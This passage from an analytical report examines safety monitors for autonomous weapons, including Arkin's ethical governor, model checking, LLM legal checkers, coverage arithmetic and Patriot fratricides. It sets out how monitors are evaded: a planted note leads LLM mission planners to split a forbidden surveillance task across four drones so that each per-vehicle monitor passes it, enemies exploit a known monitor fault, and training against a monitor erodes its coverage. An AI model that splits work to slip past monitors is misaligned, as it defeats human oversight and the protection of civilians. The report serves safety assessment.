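The two-channel argument from Sizewell B treats withholding fire as the safe state. For an air-defence battery, withholding fire is safe only if the target is not a real threat. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. A monitor that wrongly blocked a shot could have the same result.

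Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *L*<sub>m</sub> the expected number of deaths if the missile gets through, and *L*<sub>a</sub> the number of deaths if the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. If interceptors always work and every death counts equally, firing causes fewer expected deaths when

*p* × *L*<sub>m</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>a</sub>

which is the same as

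*p* > *L*<sub>a</sub> / (*L*<sub>a</sub> + *L*<sub>m</sub>)

With two people in the aircraft and 28 potential deaths on the ground, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7%. Most missiles would kill far fewer people than the one at Dhahran. If the expected toll is two, the threshold rises to 50%.

Even a low threshold required strict criteria, because friendly aircraft were so common. If the starting odds are nine missiles to 41,000 sorties, the evidence on a track would have to be about 325 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft to reach the 7% threshold, and about 4,600 times as likely to reach 50%. In a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly flights, much weaker evidence would be enough. A monitor with one fixed rule could therefore be too permissive in one war and too strict in another, and proving its code correct would not detect either problem.

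The American response to the second shootdown shows that a strict rule can stop a weapon from doing its job. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the decision in effect put Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

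Both kinds of error are still possible in air defence. An Iranian drone strike killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, according to Senator Tammy Baldwin's letter to Central Command (Baldwin, 2026). Within about a day, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Early reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, may have fired the missiles, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* argues that the coalition's national systems still could not share radar tracks quickly enough to coordinate their fire.

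### Written rules and learned targeting

In 2003, Patriot classified targets with rules that people had written, not with a learned model. The British board could therefore examine the missile criteria, conclude that they were too broad and say how to narrow them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that training data and model weights can now contain similar misclassifications. Investigators would find these harder to identify, because no line of a neural network's code defines what counts as a missile.

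A learned classifier might also have avoided the first shootdown, since software trained on enough radar tracks could distinguish a descending Tornado from a missile more accurately than a few broad limits could. But a war with nine relevant missiles provides few real examples, and simulated ones might not include two radars interfering with each other or a descending jet with a failed transponder. Even with a better classifier, the transponder would still have been broken and the battery would still have had no connection to its headquarters.

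The shootdowns therefore provide little evidence about how often learned targeting would fail. They are more relevant to the monitor, because a simple monitor also applies rules that people wrote before the battle. Patriot's software was much more complicated than a monitor should be, but its complexity did not cause the Tornado to match the criteria for a missile.

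## Arkin's ethical governor

Most monitors described so far check a physical quantity such as height, position or roll rate. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, built a prototype that checks whether an attack is lawful. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines at a safe speed. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program for ethical reasoning by machines.

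The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It stores the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) as logical statements. It can block an attack, or change the weapon and the release point. Of the monitors in this report, it comes closest to checking the most important condition, that the weapon never attacks anyone it is forbidden to attack.

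### How the governor checks an attack

The prototype runs through these steps each time the weapon's software proposes to use lethal force:

1. Gather evidence. Perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty. The governor combines this with maps and mission orders to produce statements such as "target discriminated" (identified with enough certainty), "target within kill zone" and "target near a cultural landmark".
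2. Check the prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. Prohibitions from the law of war sit in a permanent store, and those from the mission's orders in a temporary one.
3. Check the obligations. At least one must apply, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. Search for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.
5. Permit the attack or suppress it. After a suppression the aircraft resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule caused the block.

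In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if

*D* ∧ ¬(*F*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *F*<sub>m</sub>) ∧ (*O*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *O*<sub>n</sub>) ∧ *H*

*D* means the target is discriminated, each *F* is a prohibition, each *O* is an obligation, and *H* means the search found an acceptable way to attack.

The third step is stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that nobody has ordered. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this step helps to assign responsibility, because every shot then traces back to an obligation that one person wrote and another accepted.

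The search in step 4 begins with the most effective weapon. It considers every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least estimated harm. The governor compares this harm with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
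|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is too great, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it may not find the least harmful attack. In the prototype's made-up figures, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can harm them within 20 feet. If the bomb's estimated harm is within the limit, the governor selects it without evaluating the missile.

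### Two simulated attacks

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone carrying Hellfire missiles and GBU-12 bombs. They set the drone's main software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor would restrain it.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor produces the statements "target within kill zone", "target is discriminated", "target in proximity of a cultural landmark" and "target is a muster" (a gathering of troops). One stored prohibition has the form

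target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark

Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack without needing to check the obligations. The scenario is based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

This rule is simple because programmers had already settled the hard questions. They decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, chose what "near" means, and made the ban absolute. Under the law of war, however, cultural property can lose some of its protection if an enemy uses it for military purposes.

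In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The obligation to engage convoys applies, and no prohibition applies to the target itself. The governor then rejects release positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the attack because the target's score allows low collateral damage.

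The logic worked as intended in both cases. However, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the researchers supplied the necessary information about the targets in each scenario. The simulations therefore did not test how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack if the drone had to identify the soldiers, the convoy and the taxi itself.

### The operator's override

Arkin and colleagues also designed a way for people to overrule the governor. A variable called "permission to fire" combines the governor's decision with the operator's override:

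| Governor | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately. An attack that the governor has blocked can go ahead only if two people separately authorise it after reading an explanation of each rule they would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding a block and suggest that it may be wise to leave this option out of the system.

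The table describes an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's decision. This could be dangerous if engineers implemented it literally. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator sets the override to stop it. If the governor then detects a hospital nearby and withdraws its permission, the same override would now enable the attack. The two-person rule should prevent this if the software applies it whenever the governor's decision changes. Separate controls for stopping and enabling would be safer, as the Patriot launchers' "ready" setting showed in 2003.

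### Where a proof would have to stop

Engineers could realistically prove the governor's constraint logic correct. If the rules use 20 true-or-false statements, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations, and a computer can check them all. For each one, it can confirm that the governor never permits an attack when a prohibition applies or when no obligation does. The other parts of the governor are harder:

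| Part of the governor | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions and obligations | Correct decisions for every combination of statements | The statements are true and the rules are right |
| Kill zones and protected sites | Correct geometry | The map, the site list and the reported position are right |
| Harm estimate | Correct arithmetic and search | The blast figures are right and the software knows where people are |
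| Target discrimination | Very little if the software is learned | The software has identified the target correctly |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan stated the last assumption themselves. They called it "a major assumption of this research" that the weapon can discriminate targets accurately "despite the fog of war". They also required a measure of uncertainty with each identification.

Even with proven logic, the governor is therefore only as reliable as its inputs. If the perception software classifies a farmer's tractor as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, and the governor's rules contain an obligation to engage armoured vehicles and no prohibition that applies, the governor permits the attack, just as a perfect area monitor would.

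The software that proposes the attack uses the same perception system as the governor, so one misidentification makes both channels fail. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this is a shared cause. The design allowed outside intelligence to correct the drone's own identification, which would make the governor more independent, but the researchers had not yet decided how to combine the two.

Requiring a high degree of certainty reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose officers set the threshold at 95% and the software's certainty figures are accurate. Of 1,000 targets that only just pass, about 50 will be misidentified. In a new country, or against an enemy who uses decoys, the certainty figures may be wrong.

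### Arkin's case for machines over frightened soldiers

Arkin does not expect autonomous weapons to be perfectly ethical, but thinks they could eventually behave better than soldiers do. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives several reasons:

- A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target's identity is doubtful.
- It may carry sensors that see more than a soldier can, and combine information from many sources faster.
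- Its designers can leave out anger and fear.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore information that contradicts what they expect. This may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It could record and report abuses by the soldiers beside it.

Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Anger roughly doubled the rate of mistreatment.

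These figures are good evidence that training does not prevent abuse, but they don't measure how often a machine would mistake a civilian for a fighter. If soldiers carried out 20 wrongful attacks in every 10,000, half from anger and half by mistake, a machine that never attacked from anger but made three times as many mistakes would carry out 30 wrongful attacks.

The argument about self-protection seems the strongest, but a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage and leaves the decision to a person. Arkin replies that people have also abused remotely piloted drones, and that distance can make killing easier. The point about ignoring contradictory information is weaker. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a British Tornado jet, so the computer itself gave the crew the wrong expectation.

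In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the research "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. Arkin considers an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable. If machines turn out to protect civilians better than soldiers can, armed forces might even have a moral duty to use them.

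### Whether distinction and proportionality can become rules

The law of war's principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Its principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that programmers cannot turn the distinction between civilians and combatants into code because the law gives no definition of a civilian that a computer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant. Sharkey therefore calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on other systems, which nobody had yet built.

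Parts of this criticism now look too strong. Sharkey wrote that sensors could identify something as a human but provide little other information, whereas current software can recognise many kinds of weapon and vehicle. Sharkey also said that the governor had no inference engine, but the prototype did include a logic interpreter, although it could only apply rules to the statements it received. Better recognition still does not supply the missing definition, because correctly identifying a rifle does not establish whether the person carrying it is a shepherd or a soldier.

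Arkin's answer is "bounded morality", his term for using such weapons only in narrow situations where a few rules are enough. He has in mind wars between states, not the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. In a tank battle in an empty desert, a list of vehicle types might replace most of the legal judgment. *Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but defends the intuition that something is wrong with such targeting even there.

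Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aim point that cause the least harm, and the hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. If 200 children are in a school near the target, good software might reduce the deaths to 50, but someone still has to judge whether to attack.

The governor's search addresses the easy problem, but a person has already made the hard judgment by giving the target a military necessity score from 1 to 5. The governor's table uses that score to determine how much damage to permit. At level 5 it permits its highest category of damage, so it sets no upper limit. The score can also go out of date during a mission, since a convoy that was bringing ammunition to the front in the morning may be carrying wounded soldiers away by the afternoon.

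Programmers can therefore write both principles as rules that a computer can evaluate. But the rules contain terms such as "combatant" and "military necessity", and a person or software must still decide whether those terms apply. Unless an officer can decide in advance, as with a small geofence and a short deadline, that decision depends on software that nobody can prove correct.

### Who controls the rules and who answers for them

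In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) objects to the comparison with a steam engine. The people who design and run an engine want its governor to work, but an army that owns a weapon may want it to fire when the governor forbids it. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He also warns that programmers would end up regulating the battlefield without public scrutiny. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that the use of autonomous war robots could be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

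The two-person override and the automatic reports to outside authorities make it harder for one officer to break the rules secretly. But they offer little protection if the government itself wants looser rules, because it can change the stored constraints or remove the governor. Littlewood and Rushby's argument concerns accidental faults, so their formula does not cover an owner who deliberately disables the monitor.

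Sharkey sees a different problem, which is that nobody could easily tell whether to blame the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved the weapon. Arkin and colleagues try to settle this before each mission with a program called a responsibility advisor. It checks the operator's authority and training and displays every obligation in plain text. The operator must accept each one, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type a name to take final responsibility.

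Responsibility also falls on the people who write the rules of engagement, those who translate them into logic, and any developer who adds a constraint. So that responsibility can still be assigned, Arkin and colleagues advise against using neural networks and similar learned methods in the governor and the other ethical components. One component may change the constraints between missions, but the operator must be able to inspect each change, and nothing may change during a mission.

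In a feasibility experiment, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the screens worked, but not that operators would understand them or act differently. An operator can accept "do not attack near cultural property" without knowing that a programmer has set "near" at 50 metres. If that distance is wrong, the operator who signed can be blamed for the strike, but the signature does not help prevent it.

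The wider design also includes a variable called "guilt", which rises when people report ethical violations. If it passes a set limit, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and objects that such names encourage lawmakers to believe robots have moral awareness. The variable could still be a useful safeguard under a plainer name, and engineers could easily verify it, but it would only work after somebody had noticed and reported a violation.

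### What model checking proved about later governors

Researchers in Liverpool and Bristol have since verified systems similar to the governor for robots and civilian aircraft rather than weapons. They mainly use model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program to test whether a stated property always holds.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied it to a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each action available to a robot and selects the least harmful, giving humans priority over the robot. In earlier experiments with small physical robots, some played humans walking towards a hole and another used the engine to try to save them. It always diverted a lone human. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

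The researchers rebuilt this scenario on a grid of 25 squares. They could not prove that no human would fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot detected the danger to either human and had a safe path, that human would not fall. They also calculated that the first human would never fall, but that the second would fall with a probability of about 72%.

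They then removed the grid and tested the engine alone. They gave it four actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, cases. The model checker confirmed that the engine chose an action predicted to end with a human in the hole only if every other action had the same predicted result. The engine followed its priorities in every case, yet in the grid simulation one of the humans usually fell.

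Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain why they accept such a limited guarantee. A model of the real world needs many assumptions, and these can be hard for users to see. They therefore replace the property

□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens, with

□ **B** ¬bad

which means that the program never "believes" that something bad happens. A belief here is just a statement in the program's memory, and it may be false. The model checker tries every combination of inputs the program could receive, so the proof holds whatever the sensors report. Dennis and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their effects in the world.

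The Ethan system, which Dennis and Fisher review, applied a similar approach to an unmanned aircraft in an emergency. Each available plan was labelled with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people", and a policy ranked those principles. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) gives the example of landing in a field with overhead power lines, where the aircraft could damage infrastructure and objects on the ground. Model checking proved that the aircraft's program would choose a plan that violated a principle only if all the other plans were worse.

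A verified governor on a weapon could have the same guarantee. It would never permit an attack on a target listed as a civilian in its memory, but it would permit an attack on a civilian whom the perception software had labelled a soldier, without violating its specification. The guarantee is still worth proving because it rules out faults in the decision logic, so investigators can look for the cause in the inputs or the rules.

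The checks can also help lawyers. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool that checks the same code the agent will run, and suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language. A legal officer could then read "the weapon never fires within 500 metres of a listed hospital" and decide whether that is what the orders require.

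### Machine-checked rules of engagement

Recent proposals keep Arkin's idea of formal rules but separate them more clearly from the system they control. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that engineers write social, legal and ethical rules in a formal language, and that a separate enforcer apply them while the system runs. The rules are easy to change, which would suit a military mission, but each change would need a new review.

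*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans into legal instruments that a computer executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. For some types of engagement, the system would authorise force only if several designated officers each allowed it after a separate legal check. An unauthorised update to a learned model could cause the system to lose its authorisation. The paper's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

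These measures would answer part of Matthias's objection, because no single office would control the rules. But they don't determine whether the vehicle in the camera image is a tank, so the weapon could still apply a correct rule, approved by several officers, to the wrong object.

### Language models as legal checkers

A language model can read rules written in ordinary English, which seems to avoid having to define every term. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) uses one model to plan missions and a second, called JudgeLLM, to check the plans against rules. For a simulated checkpoint, the rules forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms "hostile intent". If intent is ambiguous, the system should continue defensive monitoring.

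Arkin's programmers would have needed to turn "hostile intent" into a true-or-false statement. A language model can instead estimate intent from a description of how a driver behaved, but engineers cannot fully prove that its answers are correct because nobody has specified exactly what it should answer in every case.

Tests also show that language models make mistakes about the law. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested several models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31.0%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. How often a model refused military requests did not predict whether it complied with the law when it answered.

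Other work finds similar weaknesses or measures them differently:

- Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, found overall scores between 0.339 and 0.577 on reasoning about human rights law, which is a related but separate field.
- *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts attacks on purely civilian targets separately from those on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and the military. Any attack of the first kind counts as a clear breach, but the second kind may be lawful and needs a judgment about proportionality.

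Models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 will probably score higher. But even if a model handled all 136 WARBENCH scenarios correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and that bound would apply only to attacks that resembled a random sample of those scenarios. A drone whose radio link is jammed would also have to rely on a small onboard model, and such models may remain well behind the best ones.

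Assessors cannot claim that a learned checker is perfect, because its errors vary from one demand to the next, like those of the targeting software. Developers generally expect a learned model to make some mistakes. Assessors therefore have two fallible channels, the checker and the targeting software, and cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

Suppose the targeting software proposes a wrongful attack on 1 demand in 1,000, and a learned checker misses 8% of wrongful attacks in general. If the two failed independently, a wrongful attack would get through about once in 12,500 demands. But the cases the targeting software gets wrong may also be hard for the checker, especially if the checker relies on a description produced by the same perception system. If the checker misses half of those cases, a wrongful attack gets through about once in 2,000 demands.

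Governors that contain learned software have the same difficulty. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a system that predicts the ethical risk of a robot arm's intended actions and then filters its decisions. The filter may be simple enough to verify, but how well it protects people depends on how accurate the predictions are.

A language model could still help a verified governor if, like the camera software on a geofenced weapon, it could only block attacks. It could then stop some attacks that the governor's proven limits would allow, such as one on a truck with a red cross partly hidden by mud, but it would also block some lawful attacks by mistake.

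## Which wrongful killings a perfect monitor would miss

How much a monitor reduces wrongful engagements depends mainly on its coverage. The following illustration adds shared causes to the earlier coverage formula for a weapon. Its figures are hypothetical.

Suppose that learned targeting, with nothing to check it, would commit a wrongful engagement in 1 attack in 100. In 30% of these cases the attack violates the property that the monitor checks, for example because the aim point lies outside the permitted area. The monitor is imperfect with probability 0.001, and shared causes add 0.00001. For the types of failure that the monitor covers, the two-channel argument from Sizewell B gives a bound of

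0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.000013

The monitor does nothing about the other 70%, which contribute

0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007

The total is about 0.00701, or 1 in 143. A flawless monitor would barely change it:

| Coverage | Total with this monitor | Total with a flawless monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 143 | 1 in 143 |
| 60% | 1 in 249 | 1 in 249 |
| 90% | 1 in 981 | 1 in 990 |
| 99% | 1 in 8,340 | 1 in 9,091 |

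The monitor would need coverage of about 99.2% to bring the total down to 1 wrongful engagement in 10,000 attacks. If coverage stayed at 30%, the targeting software's own rate would have to improve to about 1 in 7,800, and demonstrating that rate would take about 23,000 trials without a failure.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that the critical properties are the right ones, so that every failure violates them. In effect, they assume 100% coverage and include any doubt about it in *C*, the probability of a shared cause. An assessor who did the same for this weapon would have to set *C* at about 0.007, which is 700 times the value they suggest.

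The assumption suits some of the earlier cases much better than others:

| Monitor | What it checks | Dangerous failures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B secondary channel | Reactor measurements | All but the rarest faults |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Predicted path against terrain | Most flights into the ground |
| X-62A envelope monitor | Speed and manoeuvres | Almost no wrongful engagements |
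| Geofence | Place and time | Strikes outside the area or after the deadline |
| Patriot area limit | Predicted impact point | Neither of the 2003 shootdowns |
| Ethical governor | Rules applied to labelled targets | Forbidden attacks, if the labels are right |

Coverage is high for the reactor and the F-16 because the danger is physical and instruments can measure it. The airliner incidents involved a shared cause on the A340 and a false intervention on Flight 903, and the calculation leaves out both.

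### Nine ways past a flawless monitor

An autonomous weapon could still wrongfully kill people in at least nine ways even if a faultless monitor checked the place, the time and the number of releases.

Misidentification inside the permitted area may well be the most common cause of wrongful killings that a perfect monitor would miss. If the software labels a power company's truck with a raised boom as a missile launcher, the monitor allows the attack.

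Surrender or injury can give a person legal protection without changing anything the monitor measures. Suppose a drone disables a tank, and the wounded crew crawl out and lie beside it. A second drone finds the tank inside the permitted area before the deadline, so the monitor allows it to attack.

The monitor would allow disproportionate attacks because it does not measure an attack's military value. A motorcycle courier carrying enemy orders may be a lawful target on an empty road. If the courier stops outside a crowded bakery, an attack that kills 15 customers would almost certainly be excessive, but the monitor would still allow it because the place and time are within the limits.

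Wrong data can mislead the targeting software and the monitor at once, as the old embassy address did in Belgrade. If a mission file lists a building as a barracks but refugees moved in last month, the software proposes the attack and the monitor finds no protected site there. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the rest of a system is diverse. They cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the angle of the airflow. That software had no independent backup.

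Enemy soldiers can deceive a weapon by producing the readings its software responds to. They could transmit false satellite signals or put a plywood gun in an inhabited farmyard. The weapon would attack the decoy, the monitor would allow the attack because the farmyard was inside the permitted area, and the blast could kill the family living there.

After a weapon is released, the scene around its target can change too late for any check. For example, a truck that was alone on the road at the last check may pull in beside a bus queue before the weapon hits it.

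Attacks that are each acceptable can also be excessive in total. Eight drones might each destroy one electrical substation, with little expected harm from any single strike, and together cut the power to every hospital in a city. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission that failed in this way. The orders forbade four uncrewed vehicles to assemble a full profile of a protected site. A planted note led the language models that planned the mission to split the work, so one vehicle collected coordinates, another images, a third communications data and the fourth access routes. Each vehicle's own monitor reported no violation. Only a monitor that combined all four sets of reports detected the violation.

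A monitor that works as intended can still cause deaths by withholding fire. It might block a drone guarding a checkpoint from firing at a truck bomb because the truck is too close to a clinic on the protected list, and the bomb might then kill soldiers at the checkpoint. The calculation above excludes these deaths because they are not wrongful engagements, but an armed force has to count them when deciding whether to use the monitor.

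People can also switch the monitor off or widen its limits. After several blocked attacks, an officer might replace a 1-kilometre square with a 20-kilometre one. The monitor would enforce the new boundary just as reliably, but it would block fewer of the software's mistakes because more of them would fall inside.

### When an enemy chooses the demands

The two-channel bound requires that an assessor who learns the monitor is imperfect gains no information about whether the targeting software will fail on a given demand. Littlewood and Rushby prove the bound for a demand selected at random from those the system meets in operation, but in war an enemy selects some of the demands.

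An enemy who knows nothing about the monitor's faults can make the targeting software fail more often, for example by using decoys or smoke. Assessors can still multiply this higher failure rate by the monitor's probability of imperfection.

The multiplication is no longer valid if the enemy has found a fault in the monitor, perhaps by studying a captured drone. Suppose the boundary check gives the wrong answer when position reports arrive out of order, and a certain pattern of jamming makes them do so. The enemy could combine that jamming with decoys placed outside the permitted area, to draw drones onto their own side's troops or across a neutral border. The fault in the monitor then makes the software more likely to fail too, because the enemy arranges for both to fail at once.

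If the enemy could use the fault to cause a wrongful strike in half of all attacks, the product would be 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, compared with 0.000003 for random demands. At 30% coverage, the total would rise only from about 0.0070 to 0.0075, because most of it would still come from uncovered failures. At 99% coverage, it would rise about fivefold, from 0.00012 to 0.00061. Keeping the enemy from studying the monitor therefore matters most where coverage is high. Using several monitor designs across a fleet would limit how many drones one fault exposes.

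A flawless monitor has no such fault for the enemy to exploit, but the enemy can still exploit failures the monitor doesn't cover, such as an attack on the decoy in the farmyard. The monitor could then cover a much smaller share of failures in combat than in tests.

### Why coverage changes when the software does

Popov and Strigini studied programs that check the output of other programs in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010). They observe that engineers have argued for years about the value of building two full versions of a program, yet accept checkers as obviously good practice. Assessing a checker is at least as hard as assessing a second version, because the share of failures it catches depends on which failures the main program produces.

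A checker is "partial" if its specification lets some failures through for the sake of simplicity. For example, a checker for a program that calculates sines might reject any answer above 1. It would catch an answer of 3 but allow 0.3 where the right answer was 0.8. If most of the program's wrong answers are above 1, the checker's coverage, the share of failures it catches, is high. If programmers fix those errors, coverage falls even though the checker is the same. In principle, a change in the program or its inputs can move coverage to any value from 0 to 100%.

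Popov and Strigini also warn against measuring coverage separately for each class of demand and then averaging. Suppose half of a weapon's attacks are in open desert, where the software goes wrong in 0.1% of attacks and the monitor catches 90% of the errors. The other half are in towns, where the figures are 1.9% and 10%. Average coverage is 50%, which suggests that the monitor misses an error in 0.5% of all attacks. But nearly all the errors occur in towns, so the true coverage is 14% and the monitor misses an error in 0.86% of attacks.

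An experiment with a simulated car showed how large the effect of retraining can be. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions along the way. Their monitor was a conventional program with its own laser scanner, which braked when an obstacle came too close. They drove each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the crashes with it to see how many it prevented. Two of the five versions compare as follows:

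| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the later version crashed less often than the earlier one, but with the monitor it crashed more often. Training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but after training there were more crashes that it could not prevent. Across all traffic levels, an assessor who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the later version's crash rate by 39%.

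The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers only to prove that such reversals can happen. They do not know how common reversals are.

A newer experiment had a better outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged whether the arm had succeeded. In one kind of failure, a "hover", the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. As training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, the share of hovers that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. But hovers became so rare that wrongly accepted ones fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%.

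The tray's rim explains most of this. It can hide the gap under a low cube from the camera, and a larger share of the remaining hovers were low. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Refitting the robot's controller without selecting successful attempts also raised the share of accepted hovers, to 41.4%, so part of the change came from how the researchers updated the controller.

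Retraining makes the whole system worse only if the failure rate falls by a smaller factor than the uncovered share of failures rises. Low initial coverage leaves less room for this to happen. If coverage is 30%, retraining that cuts attempted wrongful engagements by more than 30% must reduce the number that get past the monitor, even if coverage drops to zero. If coverage is 90%, the cut would have to exceed 90% to guarantee this.

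### Training with the monitor switched on

Neither experiment used the monitor's verdicts in training. Using them could shift coverage further. Suppose developers penalise the targeting software each time the monitor blocks an attack, and this removes 90% of the errors that the monitor covers. In the opening illustration, covered errors would fall from 0.003 to 0.0003 and uncovered ones would stay at 0.007. The software's own failure rate would fall by 27%, but coverage would drop from 30% to about 4%, and the complete weapon would commit almost as many wrongful engagements as before.

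This kind of training can also undermine the independence step. If the monitor is faulty, the software receives no penalty for the errors the monitor misses, so it may keep making those errors while it unlearns the others. An imperfect monitor would then make the software more likely to fail in the situations where the monitor fails. Developers can reduce this risk by penalising every error they can identify, whether or not the monitor blocked it.

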